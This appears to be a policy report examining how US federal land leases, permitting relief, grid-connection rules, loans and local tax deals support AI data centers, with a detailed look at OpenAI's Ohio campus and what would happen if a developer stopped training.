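
### Military bases and public land

Two other departments have land that AI companies could use. In his July 2025 order, Trump told the Defense Department to identify sites on military bases and lease them competitively to Qualifying Projects. The main law on such leases, 10 U.S.C. 2667, makes them less secure for the tenant than the Oak Ridge terms do. By default, a lease can last no more than five years, and the secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force can revoke it at any time. The secretary may lift either limit after deciding that this would promote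 national defense or be in the public interest. The tenant must pay at least fair market value, in cash or in kind.

A lender is unlikely to finance a gigawatt campus on a five-year lease that the landlord can cancel at will. A large data center on a base will therefore probably need exceptions to both the five-year limit and the right to cancel. Officials can decide whether to grant these for each project, but if they give up the right to cancel, they lose the easiest way to punish the tenant later.

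The Interior Department manages large areas of public land in the West. In September 2026 the journalist Jade Lozada counted data center proposals on at least 17,600 acres of this land in six states, more than 20 times the area on offer at Paducah. The Energy Department's experience suggests that many of these data centers will not be built.

### What this means for a tenant that stops training

The Energy Department based its choices on whether a company could raise tens of billions of dollars, pay rent for decades and clean up afterward. Brookfield says it manages more than $1 trillion in assets. OpenAI, which relied on NVIDIA's guarantee in Ohio, would have struggled to meet the same financial tests alone. Google or Amazon could meet them easily because of their balance sheets, not their models.

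An AI developer that rented space at one of these sites would not hold the land, so it could not lose it by stopping training. If it kept paying rent and used the chips for inference, it would still be doing one of the two things the department asked for at Oak Ridge. Officials who disapproved of the halt would need some other ground for acting against Brookfield's or Amentum's lease.

If the AI developer gave up its space, the site developer might need the department's approval for its next customer. The department could then block a particular company or encourage the site developer to choose one it preferred. But the department wants the rent and has promised the local community jobs, so it would have little reason to leave the building empty, even if the highest bidder was a rival that was still training.

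A developer that stopped training before signing could lose a place at Paducah to a competitor without any official taking part in the decision. Brookfield needs customers whose commitments will satisfy its lenders, and a developer that had just stopped training would probably want less capacity and be less certain of its future revenue. But construction is due to finish in 2031, so the competitor might wait years for much of the capacity there. A developer that paused for a year in 2027 could be training again before the campus was complete, if it had kept enough computing capacity elsewhere.

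## What does permitting relief change, and for which projects?

Permitting relief speeds up federal decisions, so it helps a project only to the extent that the project needs those decisions. Most data centers are on private land, where the federal government may have little to approve.

### Which federal approvals a data center needs

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. A data center therefore comes under NEPA only when a federal agency must make a decision about it, such as whether to lease it land, lend it money or let its builder fill in a wetland. A company building with private money on private land without wetlands may avoid NEPA, even if its campus uses as much power as a city.

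When NEPA does apply, the amount of work depends on the project's expected effects. A project with significant effects needs an environmental impact statement, which can take years. If an agency isn't sure whether the effects will be significant, it writes a shorter environmental assessment. For actions that normally have no significant effect, agencies adopt categorical exclusions, which let them skip both documents.

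Wetlands can bring a private project under federal review. Under section 404 of the Clean Water Act, a builder needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers to put soil or rock into protected wetlands and streams. The Corps also maintains nationwide permits, which are standing approvals for small jobs. A builder that meets their conditions doesn't need an individual permit.

A campus that generates its own electricity also needs air permits. Gas turbines and diesel backup generators emit nitrogen oxides, and a large new source of pollution needs a Clean Air Act permit before construction starts. State agencies issue most of these permits under federal standards, which is why Texas approved the gas plant for OpenAI's Shackelford County campus. Congress has exempted Clean Air Act decisions from NEPA, so an air permit does not lead to a wider federal review.

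### What the July 2025 order covers

In Executive Order 14318, Trump told agencies to shorten many of these steps for Qualifying Projects. The White House text defines a "Data Center Project" as a facility with more than 100 megawatts of new load dedicated to AI training, inference, simulation or the production of synthetic data. It becomes a Qualifying Project if it meets any one of four conditions:

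- its lead sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending;
- it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand;
- it protects national security;
- the Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

These conditions exclude almost no AI data centers. Any facility large enough to fit the basic definition already meets the second condition, and it would almost certainly meet the first, because 100 megawatts of capacity costs about $2.6 billion at Abilene's prices, including chips. The conditions matter more for the other projects that can qualify, which include power lines, gas pipelines, turbines and chip factories.

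Trump told agencies to list their existing categorical exclusions that could help Qualifying Projects, and to work with the White House's Council on Environmental Quality on new ones. Federal loans and grants can bring a private project under NEPA, but he told agencies to presume that federal money covering less than half of a project's cost does not give them enough control to require a review.

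The fast-track list is part of FAST-41, a program Congress created in 2015 for large infrastructure projects. The federal Permitting Council publishes the permit schedules of "transparency projects" on an online dashboard. For "covered projects," agencies must also coordinate their reviews on a joint timetable. Trump told the council to quickly move eligible data centers from transparency to covered status. Neither status guarantees approval, and the timetable doesn't help a data center that needs no federal permits.

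In the same order, Trump told the Corps to consider a nationwide permit for data centers. He told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to revise its air, water and toxic-substance rules and to find contaminated industrial sites that builders could reuse. Agencies were also to hold one endangered-species consultation covering ten years of common construction work, instead of a separate one for each project.

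### What agencies and Congress have done

The Corps made the requested change in its 2026 nationwide permits, which explicitly cover AI data centers under the standing permit for commercial development. That permit allows a project to fill up to half an acre of wetlands. A campus can cover hundreds of acres, so a builder can use the permit only if it can lay out the campus around most of the wetlands on the site. Data centers could probably have used the previous version of this permit, so the main benefit is certainty that they qualify.

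*Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026) reports that over the summer the EPA exempted "islanded" power plants from rules on certain pollutants that cause acid rain. These plants supply a data center without connecting to the grid. They still need construction permits, which states can hold up, as Texas did this fall. BloombergNEF, a research firm, estimates that completing every gas plant planned for a data center site would raise US power-sector emissions about 10% above their 2025 level.

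The effects of the categorical exclusions and the fast-track list are less clear. An exclusion suits a substation or a short power line better than a gigawatt campus, whose effects are hard to call insignificant. The Permitting Council estimates that FAST-41 can save roughly 18 months, but there does not seem to be a documented case of a data center opening sooner because of it.

Congress went further than the order in some respects with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Trump signed on December 3, 2026. The act changes federal permitting for infrastructure of all kinds. According to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026), opponents now have 150 days to sue over a NEPA review, down from as many as six years. For projects whose public comment period comes after the signing, they must also have raised the issue during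 that period. If a judge finds a flaw, the agency has to correct its review, but the project can go ahead in the meantime.

FAST-41 already gave covered projects a two-year deadline for filing lawsuits against them. Every project now has a shorter deadline, so FAST-41 coverage is less of an advantage than it was.

The best evidence on how much time this could save comes from energy projects. Joule Post cites a study by Resources for the Future, a research institute, in which solar and wind projects that faced lawsuits took 53 months to begin operating, compared with 38 months for the others. Lawsuits may not explain all of that 15-month gap, because opponents may sue over the most difficult projects, which would have been slow anyway. A data center could benefit indirectly if the power line it is waiting for avoids such a delay.

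An earlier bill aimed more directly at data centers, the Protect American AI Act, did not pass the House. In *How We Rallied a Big Coalition*, the environmental law group Earthjustice describes organizing against the bill, which it considered a special exemption from laws that protect communities. The law that passed both benefits and burdens the industry. ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026) reports that data centers will have to pay for their own grid connections.

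### State and local opposition

When Trump signed his order, the law firm Bracewell (2025) pointed out that it does not bind state environmental permitting agencies. Cities and counties also still control zoning and building permits. Liu and colleagues note that the vast majority of data centers are on private land and depend on these authorities. The new law limits some state powers, including the power to block projects over water quality, but leaves most of the others unchanged.

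In polling by the energy news site Heatmap, 71% of Americans said they would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42% a year earlier (*What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers*, 2026). A Pew Research Center survey in September 2026 found that about three in five would not want one in their community.

Voters have acted on these views. Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, counted 47 local ballot measures on data centers that went to a vote in 2026 by November 4. Voters chose tighter controls in 46 of them, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). At least 17 of the measures that passed in the November elections were complete bans.

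City councils and state governments are imposing limits too. Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend its moratorium until June 30, 2027. Memphis, the home of Colossus 1, has a temporary pause. CalMatters' *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026) counted at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans that local governments in California had passed or proposed since June. New York has the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale (very large) data centers. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that other states were hesitant to copy it in August, but candidates who campaigned on pauses or restrictions have since won governorships in at least nine states.

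Local opponents have blocked or delayed many data center projects. Data Center Watch, which monitors the opposition, counted at least 106 in the first half of 2026, representing about $198 billion in planned investment. Many of those may still open. Heatmap Pro counted only cancellations and found at least 25 in 2025, more than four times as many as in 2024, PYMNTS reported. The canceled projects would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts.

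Faster federal permits would not have saved most projects like these. Tony Mendoza, a Sierra Club lawyer challenging the gas plants planned for Meta's Louisiana data center, told Bloomberg the case relies heavily on state law. In New Mexico, where activists are fighting Oracle's data center construction, the head of the nonprofit New Energy Economy said opponents could still block many projects.

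Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a federal moratorium on new data center construction, and in July 2026 the top Democrat on a House committee considering data center electricity costs also called for one, according to PYMNTS. A ban on new construction would apply whether or not a developer had stopped training.

### Would the relief depend on who is training?

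Eligibility under the order depends on a project's size and purpose, not on the quality of its tenant's models. Inference counts as well as training, as it does at Oak Ridge, so a site would still qualify if its tenant had stopped training. The project's sponsor, which the order defines as the lead provider of "financial and other support," does not have to be the AI tenant.

The Secretaries' power to designate projects is the most obvious opening for favoritism, but the order limits it. A Secretary can designate only a Data Center Project or a project for its components, and a data center with 100 megawatts or less of new AI load does not fit the definition. Larger ones qualify without being designated. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), makes the power sound broader, as if it covered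 almost any data center a Secretary chooses.

A Secretary could therefore do more for a small substation or turbine-parts factory than for a frontier developer's main campus. Even if a Secretary used this power to help a favored AI developer's suppliers, that would not take a designation away from a competitor, because the number of designations is not capped.

Officials have more room for favoritism in how they handle each application. The Permitting Council's director "may" list a qualifying project but doesn't have to, and an agency can put its best staff on one permit while another waits. Staff time is limited, so a company that withdrew an application might shorten the wait for others. This is a weak form of rationing that would affect only projects still waiting on a federal decision, so a developer that stopped training in a finished building would free up no staff time.

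Some of the permits that projects need are scarcer than the relief. In areas with clean air, federal rules limit how much new pollution can accumulate, so one gas plant can use up some of the allowance that another might have needed. In areas that already violate air standards, a large new plant generally has to obtain offsetting emission cuts elsewhere. If a site developer canceled a power plant, a neighboring project might get its permit more easily. A tenant stopping training wouldn't lead to that cancellation unless the site lost its customers and could not replace them.

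Nothing in the order ends a project's eligibility because its tenant stops training, and a builder that has its permit has already received the benefit. The new permitting law also makes it harder for the federal government to withdraw final approvals, in provisions that the Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) describes as a response to political abuse. The order is less secure. Trump used it to revoke Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure, and a later president could revoke his, but that would remove the help from all Qualifying Projects, not only those whose tenants had stopped training.

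Local moratoria could still make one developer's pause useful to a rival. As more places refuse new data centers, those that already have permits become more valuable. A rival that took one over from the paused developer would avoid a zoning fight it might have lost. Federal permitting relief has done little to make local approval easier to get.

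## How does the government help data centers get electricity?

Connecting a data center to the grid can take longer than building it. Federal officials have tried to shorten the wait by changing the rules for joining the grid, keeping old power plants open, and lending money for new plants and power lines. The White House has also pressed AI companies to promise that households will not pay for data centers' power.

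### Why power takes so long

A company that wants a large grid connection applies to the local utility. Engineers study whether the existing lines and plants can serve it, and the utility builds any upgrades needed. A gigawatt connection can require a new high-voltage line with its own route and permits. Utilities and regional grid operators process these applications in queues. The queues overstate demand, because companies often apply in several places for a data center they will build only once.

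In 2024 Dominion Energy, the utility that serves northern Virginia's cluster of data centers, warned that a large new one might wait up to seven years to be connected to the grid. Power plants also wait for connections. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory calculated that the typical plant completed in 2023 had taken almost five years from application to opening, compared with less than two in 2008. Even a plant that used to be on the grid can face a long wait. Constellation Energy plans to restart the Crane nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 2027, but Nuclear News' *Constellation seeks FERC help with Crane restart* (2026) described an analysis by PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, suggesting that the plant might not be connected until 2031.

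A company can avoid some of the wait by generating its own power, but gas turbines are scarce. GE Vernova, one of the three main manufacturers, ended 2025 with orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts. That is four years of output at the 20 gigawatts a year it hoped to reach by mid-2026.

Nobody knows how much power data centers will need. Berkeley Lab estimated in 2024 that they had used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and would use 6.7% to 12% by 2028. Utilities' figures can be far higher. According to Latitude Media, AEP Texas, which serves only part of the state, expects a potential 41 gigawatts of new demand through 2030, largely from data centers. That is more than the top of Epoch AI's range for all AI data centers in the country combined in late 2027, so much of the demand may never appear.

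### Federal rules for connecting large users

The Federal Power Act divides authority over electricity between the federal government and the states, and a large data center depends on both. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power, while states control retail rates and decide where power plants go.

In October 2025 the Energy Department told FERC to write rules for the "timely, orderly, and non-discriminatory" connection of large users, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center, Large Load Interconnections* (2026). On June 18, 2026, FERC responded with orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates under section 206 of the Federal Power Act, which lets it replace terms that are unreasonable or unduly discriminatory. The operators had to defend their tariffs (their published prices and terms)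 or propose new ones. FERC wanted faster studies, protection against shifting costs to other customers, new kinds of service for users that can cut their consumption when power is short, and better ways to handle power plants built beside data centers.

The orders themselves did not change any tariff, according to Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. In October, FERC rejected most of a separate PJM plan to cut power to large users that had not brought matching new generation, because the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory, Howland reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026). The six operators filed their proposals on November 16. PJM now wants to study new power plants and new large users together in a single year-long review, according to Howland's *Grid operators file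 closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). These proposals are too recent to have sped up any connections.

FERC's orders apply to large electricity users of any kind, including factories, though FERC said that quicker connections would help the United States lead the global AI race. A grid operator that moved a frontier developer ahead of a similar customer could face a discrimination complaint. FERC also said it did not intend to disrupt agreements that large users had already negotiated, so the new rules would pose little risk to a developer with a signed agreement if it stopped training.

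### Emergency orders for old power plants

Trump promised emergency declarations for Stargate, and his administration has since relied on section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the Energy Secretary order a power plant to run during an emergency. The Energy Department has used it mainly to stop old plants from closing. By June 2026 it had issued orders for coal plants in Michigan, Indiana, Washington and Colorado, according to Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026).

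The J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close on May 31, 2025, but the Department of Energy has issued seven orders in a row to keep it open. Each order lasts at most 90 days, and the latest runs until February 12, 2027. Energy Secretary Chris Wright says in the department's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026) that keeping plants like Campbell available has prevented blackouts and probably saved lives. Environmental groups say there is no evidence that the grid ever needed Campbell. Walton (2026) reports in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* that the plant's owner has spent more than $300 million keeping it open.

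In September a federal appeals court ruled 3–0 that the department had exceeded its authority. The judges wrote that the department's reading of "emergency" invited "frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the statute" (Howland, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*, 2026). Wright issued the seventh order anyway and asked the full court to rehear the case, which could end up at the Supreme Court (Daly, *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*, 2026).

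These orders help data centers only indirectly, because the Campbell plant supplies the whole Midwestern grid and no AI company has a claim on its output. If an AI company stopped training, the plant would either keep running for everyone else or close, depending on how the courts rule.

### Loans for utilities and power lines

The Energy Department's loan office, now called the Office of Energy Dominance Financing, can lend another $289 billion. Congress refocused it in July 2025, and it now lends almost entirely for transmission, nuclear power and other plants that can run around the clock, according to Power Magazine's *World’s Largest Energy Lender Steers Federal Financing Toward Baseload, Transmission, and Nuclear*.

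The largest deal so far is a $26.5 billion loan package for Georgia Power and Alabama Power, both owned by Southern Company. The utilities will build or upgrade more than 16 gigawatts of generation, including 5 gigawatts of new gas plants. The department expects the loans to cut Southern's interest costs by more than $300 million a year, which works out to about 1.1 percentage points of interest on the full $26.5 billion. Latitude Media reported that the package would help prepare the two utilities' grids for data centers and factories while sparing ratepayers part of the cost.

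Other loans have gone to AEP Texas for about 100 transmission projects and to Alliant Energy, which received $5.1 billion for Iowa and Wisconsin. The Department of Energy has also offered up to $2.8 billion for a power line in Wyoming, but the company must still meet the department's conditions.

Nearly all the borrowers are utilities and power companies, which will repay the loans however their customers use the electricity. With $289 billion available, a loan to one utility does not prevent a loan to another, and equipment and construction crews are likely to run out before the money does. Officials can also revise this support for political reasons. Since Trump took office, they have restructured, revised or eliminated more than $83 billion of loans and commitments from the Biden years, including about $9.5 billion for wind and solar projects, which they opposed because of the kind of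 energy the projects produced.

### Nuclear restarts and new reactors

The loan office is also helping to reopen three closed nuclear plants, something ABC News' *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (2026) calls unprecedented.

| Plant | Capacity | Federal loan | Main backer or buyer | Planned restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | 800 MW | Up to $1.52 billion | Rural electric cooperatives | End of 2026 |
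| Crane, Pennsylvania | 835 MW | $1 billion | Microsoft | 2027 |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | About 600 MW | Up to $1.9 billion | Google | 2029 |

Palisades is closest to reopening. Wright said in late October that it would restart before the end of the year, according to *Palisades power plant to restart before end of year* (Combs, 2026). Crane's connection problem has eased since the spring because FERC cleared the way for it to rejoin the grid as early as 2027, Canary Media reported.

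Public money supports the Crane and Duane Arnold plants, whose output is already largely committed. Microsoft pledged $16 billion to reopen Crane, and Google agreed to fund Duane Arnold's restart. A competitor can't buy the same electricity unless Microsoft or Google gives it up. The two companies became customers because they could sign large long-term contracts, not because the government chose them for their models. Microsoft is better known for supplying computing power to AI developers than for training frontier models.

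New reactors are much further off. In June 2026 the loan office conditionally committed $17.5 billion to parts for ten large Westinghouse reactors, which together would produce more than 11 gigawatts. At each two-reactor site, Westinghouse and its partner must first put in $500 million each. The administration aims to have all ten under construction by 2030, so they can't power a data center this decade.

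### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). They agreed to build, bring or buy new power supplies for their data centers and to pay the full cost, including grid upgrades. They also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities, under which they would pay for the power set aside for them "whether they use the electricity or not" (White House, *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, 2026). The pledge also covers local jobs and the use of backup generators during shortages.

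In July another 55 utilities, 106 cooperatives, 28 data center developers and 23 governors (all Republicans) joined the pledge, according to NOTUS's *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities*. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* website now lists more than 300 organizations, including SB Energy. In late November the list included Amazon, Anthropic's partner at New Carlisle, but not Anthropic.

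The pledge is not legally binding, and a company that breaks it faces no stated penalty. After Duke Energy signed, North Carolina's governor and attorney general asked the utility to turn its promises into enforceable protections (McLaughlin, 2026, *NC leaders push Duke Energy to make federal data center pledge legally*). A bill the House passed in September would only require state regulators to consider making large customers pay the full cost of upgrades, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The research firm ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would mostly reinforce what states were already doing (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

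Even so, a company that gets a faster connection under the pledge also promises to pay for the power for years, and it would still owe the money if it stopped training.

### Do data centers raise household bills?

The best-known estimate of how much data centers raise electricity costs comes from PJM's independent market monitor. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. The monitor calculated that existing and expected data centers added $9.3 billion to the cost of the auction for the year beginning in June 2025. Households use a little over a third of the electricity in PJM's region, which has about 67 million people. If they paid that share of the added cost, the average household would pay roughly $10 more a month.

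Nationally, by contrast, researchers at Berkeley Lab and the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, found that states where electricity demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. Much of a utility's cost is fixed, so a new customer that pays its share of the existing lines can lower the bill for everyone else.

Both findings can be right, because new demand spreads costs when the grid has spare capacity and raises prices when power plants are scarce. The national study ended before PJM's higher auction prices took effect, so it is weak evidence that households there will avoid higher bills. The monitor's estimate covers only one region and leaves out any saving from sharing the cost of the lines.

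### What happens to power that a customer has reserved

If a utility builds a substation for a data center that never opens, the utility's other customers may have to pay for it. Regulators have responded by asking for more money up front. Under a 2025 Texas law, a company seeking a connection of at least 75 megawatts must pay at least $100,000 for the first study and disclose similar applications elsewhere in the state.

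Ohio went further that July, when its regulators approved a tariff for new data centers served by AEP Ohio. A customer above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the capacity it reserves, even if it uses less. The obligation lasts up to 12 years, including up to four years while the data center builds up to full use. The customer must also show that it can afford this, and it owes an exit fee if it cancels. AEP Ohio's list of proposed data centers shrank from more than 30 gigawatts to about 13 after the tariff took effect, which suggests many of the applicants had never been serious.

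If an AI developer reserved 1,000 megawatts on these terms, then stopped training and needed only a third of the capacity for inference, it would use about 333 megawatts and pay for 850. The developer would have a strong reason to let someone else use the rest, and a rival short of computing power might pay the most for it. If a site developer held the contract with the utility, the site developer would face the same charges.

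The developer could instead cancel and pay the exit fee. The utility could then offer the capacity to others in the queue, who might include a rival, a factory or a data center with no connection to frontier AI. A company that only delays may also lose its place, since many utilities and grid operators set deadlines for paying deposits, starting or finishing construction, and proving control of the site. Rules on selling or transferring a reservation vary, but a rival that rents the finished building may not need a new connection.

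Power is therefore the form of support that most clearly goes to one company at another's expense, at least until utilities can build more. A local grid with one spare gigawatt can't supply it to two companies. But only a company that can rent or build a data center nearby can use that gigawatt, so a rival across the country gains nothing directly when a developer gives up its connection. If the developer later wanted to reconnect, it would join the back of the queue and could lose years. For a pause of a year or so, it would probably do better to keep the connection and pay for power it doesn't use.

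## Who controls the Ohio site leased to OpenAI?

No single party controls OpenAI's planned campus in southern Ohio. The campus relies on the federal government, which owns part of the land, is coordinating the permits, and will own the gas plant meant to power the site. SB Energy, which SoftBank controls, will own and run the data center, and OpenAI has leased it for 20 years. If OpenAI stopped paying rent, Nvidia would decide what happened to about half of the campus. Under the publicly known terms, none of these parties could remove OpenAI just for stopping training. But the leases and the power contract do not appear to be public, and they could contain other conditions.

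### From uranium plant to OpenAI lease

The campus, PORTS-Pike, is in and around the former Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Pike County, where the government enriched uranium during the Cold War. *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day* (Salley, 2026) reports that officials broke ground on March 20, 2026. By then, the plan called for 10 gigawatts of data centers and about as much new power generation, with a first phase of 800 megawatts in 2028.

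Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* reported that nobody had publicly committed to renting the whole campus at that point. The Energy Department therefore backed the project before it had an announced frontier tenant. This is only weak evidence that officials didn't care who the tenant would be, because OpenAI was an obvious candidate. In January, OpenAI (2026) had announced that it and SoftBank were investing $1 billion in SB Energy and that OpenAI would lease a 1.2-gigawatt data center from the company.

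The Ohio lease followed on August 17. OpenAI (2026) put its share of the campus at about 8 IT-gigawatts, meaning power delivered to the computing equipment. That is nearly eight times the capacity of the largest AI data center operating today. According to 李's *软银旗下数据中心SB Energy为锁定OpenAI租户，授予估值55亿美元认股权证*, a Chinese report on SB Energy's draft prospectus, OpenAI signed 17 separate leases. The county expects up to 17 buildings, so each lease probably covers one building, with an average of about 470 megawatts.

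In a securities filing on November 19, eight months after the groundbreaking, SB Energy still classed all 8 gigawatts as contracted but not under construction, according to the summary in Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026). The company has never operated a data center. It began in 2019 as a renewable energy developer and turned to AI in 2025, and as of June 2026 its working assets were about 2.2 gigawatts of solar farms and batteries, according to Latitude Media (2026). OpenAI expects construction in Ohio to last until 2032.

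SB Energy also has to raise the money. It expects to spend about $173 billion on its contracted data centers over roughly six years, most of it in Ohio. It filed to go public in September, but The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* reported that the company might wait until next year.

### Who supplies the land, power and chips

The private part of the site covers about 2,700 acres beside the old plant, according to *Portsmouth Data Center*, the notice SB Energy filed to enter the FAST-41 permitting program. SB Energy leases the rest from the Energy Department, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI's rent. It is backing the buildings*. That lease does not appear to be public, so outsiders don't know what rent SB Energy pays or whether the department must approve a new tenant, as it would have at Oak Ridge.

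The federal land may matter less than the project's publicity implies. The federal permitting dashboard describes two data center buildings on about 1,300 acres of private land, which suggests that construction will start there rather than on the department's land. If so, officials couldn't take back OpenAI's first buildings by ending the federal lease.

These buildings do need a federal permit. SB Energy expected its effects on the site to require an individual permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, and it applied on May 27. In June the campus became the first project in FAST-41's category for high-performance computing, and federal agencies aimed to finish key reviews in late December. Forster (2026) reported in *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* that a company also applied to Ohio in May to build on the private land. In July the state's environmental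 agency asked for more information about wetlands and endangered species before it would continue a water-quality review.

In February, SB Energy unveiled plans for a 9.2-gigawatt gas plant to power the site, according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank-Backed Firm to File for IPO on Data Center Ambition* (2026). The plant should cost about $33 billion, which Japan is to provide under its trade agreement with the United States. A SoftBank affiliate separate from SB Energy is developing the plant, and the US government will own it.

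SB Energy told the Permitting Council that the Commerce Department had awarded funding to the plant under the trade agreement. But in its September prospectus, it warned investors that the gas plants still had no financing or construction contracts. Both statements can be true if Commerce has approved the project but the parties haven't completed the loans. The developer is starting with about 2 gigawatts. If Ohio's Power Siting Board approves, it hopes to begin construction in early 2027 and start generating power in the third quarter of 2028.

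The first 800 megawatts of data center can run largely on the existing grid. After that, the campus needs new power plants and new transmission lines, including a 765-kilovolt line about 50 miles long. The utility AEP Ohio is developing the lines. OpenAI says SB Energy will pay the full cost of the grid upgrades the campus needs, and Nvidia (2026) puts the spending on regional grid infrastructure at $4.2 billion or more.

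Once the gas plant is running, its federal owner might be able to pressure the campus by threatening to withhold power. Whether it could do so legally depends on the power contract. Withholding power would also cut off the customer the plant was built to serve and affect every company using the campus, including any that were still training.

Nvidia will supply all the chips. Nvidia and OpenAI say this covers the whole campus, while Fortune (2026) reports that it covers the initial phase, 4.25 of the 8 gigawatts. Nvidia expects $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue from each generation of chips installed in that phase. Its exclusive position also narrows the choice of future tenants, because a competitor such as Google, which trains models on its own chips, would have to use Nvidia's instead.

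| Part of the project | Who provides or owns it | Size or cost | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private land | SB Energy | About 2,700 acres | Federal permit pending |
| Federal land | Energy Department | Acreage unclear | Lease terms not public |
| Data center | SB Energy | 8 IT-gigawatts, up to 17 buildings | Not under construction (November 2026) |
| Gas plant | US government, with Japanese funding | 9.2 gigawatts, about $33 billion | Not yet financed (September 2026) |
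| Transmission | AEP Ohio, at SB Energy's expense | At least $4.2 billion | Main line needs state approval |
| Chips | Nvidia | $150 billion to $200 billion per generation in the first phase | Needed from 2028 |

OpenAI has invested $500 million in SB Energy, its landlord, and expects to hold a single-digit percentage of the shares after the company goes public, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion*. OpenAI also holds warrants, which are rights to buy more shares. They become usable in stages, some only if SB Energy reaches certain market values. A stake of that size doesn't give OpenAI control, but it is another reason for OpenAI to keep paying rent, since SB Energy has told investors that it is "substantially dependent on OpenAI."

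### Pike County's proposed tax deal

The Pike County (2026) term sheet of November 18 proposes that the county charge no property tax on each data center building for 15 years. In return, SB Energy would make payments that could total $1.5 billion to schools, townships and other local bodies. The county commissioners approved the term sheet as a nonbinding outline on the day it was finished. Their lawyer told the meeting that no money would arrive until the county and SB Energy signed a definitive agreement. The two sides were still negotiating on November 29, according to Buckeye Country 105.5's *Public Benefits Being Negotiated from Piketon-Area Massive Data Center Development* (2026).

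The $1.5 billion assumes that SB Energy builds everything:

- 17 buildings × $5,411,764.71 a year × 15 years = $1.38 billion
- early payments of $10 million on signing, $40 million in 2027, $50 million in 2028 and $20 million in 2029 = $120 million

SB Energy would owe the early payments even if no building was running, but it would owe the annual payments only for buildings in operation. If it stopped after nine buildings, about the size of the first phase, the total would fall to roughly $851 million.

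The exemption would probably save the company much more in tax than it would make in payments. If Ohio's share of SB Energy's $173 billion budget is proportional to its capacity, the campus will cost about $157 billion, excluding chips. Even if only a tenth of that counted as taxable property, the payments, which average $100 million a year, would be about 0.6% of the property's value, while Ohio owners commonly pay more than 1%. The actual tax bill would depend on how officials valued the buildings.

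Under the proposal, SB Energy would pay another $300 million as it financed the first, third and fifth buildings, but only if a new county port authority exempted its construction materials from sales tax. The company might also guarantee the county $1.5 billion to $2.25 billion over 15 years in place of sales tax, but the conditions depend on its talks with the state. The property tax exemption would not cover the gas plant or the transmission lines.

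None of this depends on whether OpenAI is training models. The county defines the "Company" in its proposal to include SB Energy's tenants, successors and assigns, so a replacement tenant could presumably occupy a building on the same tax terms. The county would lose money if a halt led SB Energy to build less, but not if one AI developer replaced another and kept the building running.

### Nvidia's $105 billion guaranty

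The final agreement for Nvidia's guaranty of the buildings' minimum value covers 4.25 gigawatts and limits Nvidia's total payments to $105 billion. Press reports in July had said the guaranty might cover all 10 gigawatts, at a cost of up to about $250 billion.

Even the lower figure is large for the buildings involved. At SB Energy's average construction cost, building 4.25 gigawatts would cost about $84 billion, excluding chips. The guaranteed value also includes some power and transmission costs, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center*.

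Nvidia set out the terms in a securities filing, which Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal* quotes. Two events can trigger the guaranty: OpenAI becomes insolvent and defaults on a lease as a result, or it fails to make payments under a lease. Nvidia may then choose among five responses:

- take over the lease itself;
- require SB Energy to look for another tenant;
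- start a sale;
- let the lease end;
- wait for up to a year while paying certain project costs.

Nvidia pays any remaining shortfall. For example, if Nvidia had guaranteed a lease at $10 billion and SB Energy recovered $7 billion through a new lease or a sale, Nvidia would generally owe $3 billion. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for any such payment. The Next Web points out that this promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent. The promise would matter a great deal if OpenAI abandoned the lease while it still had money.

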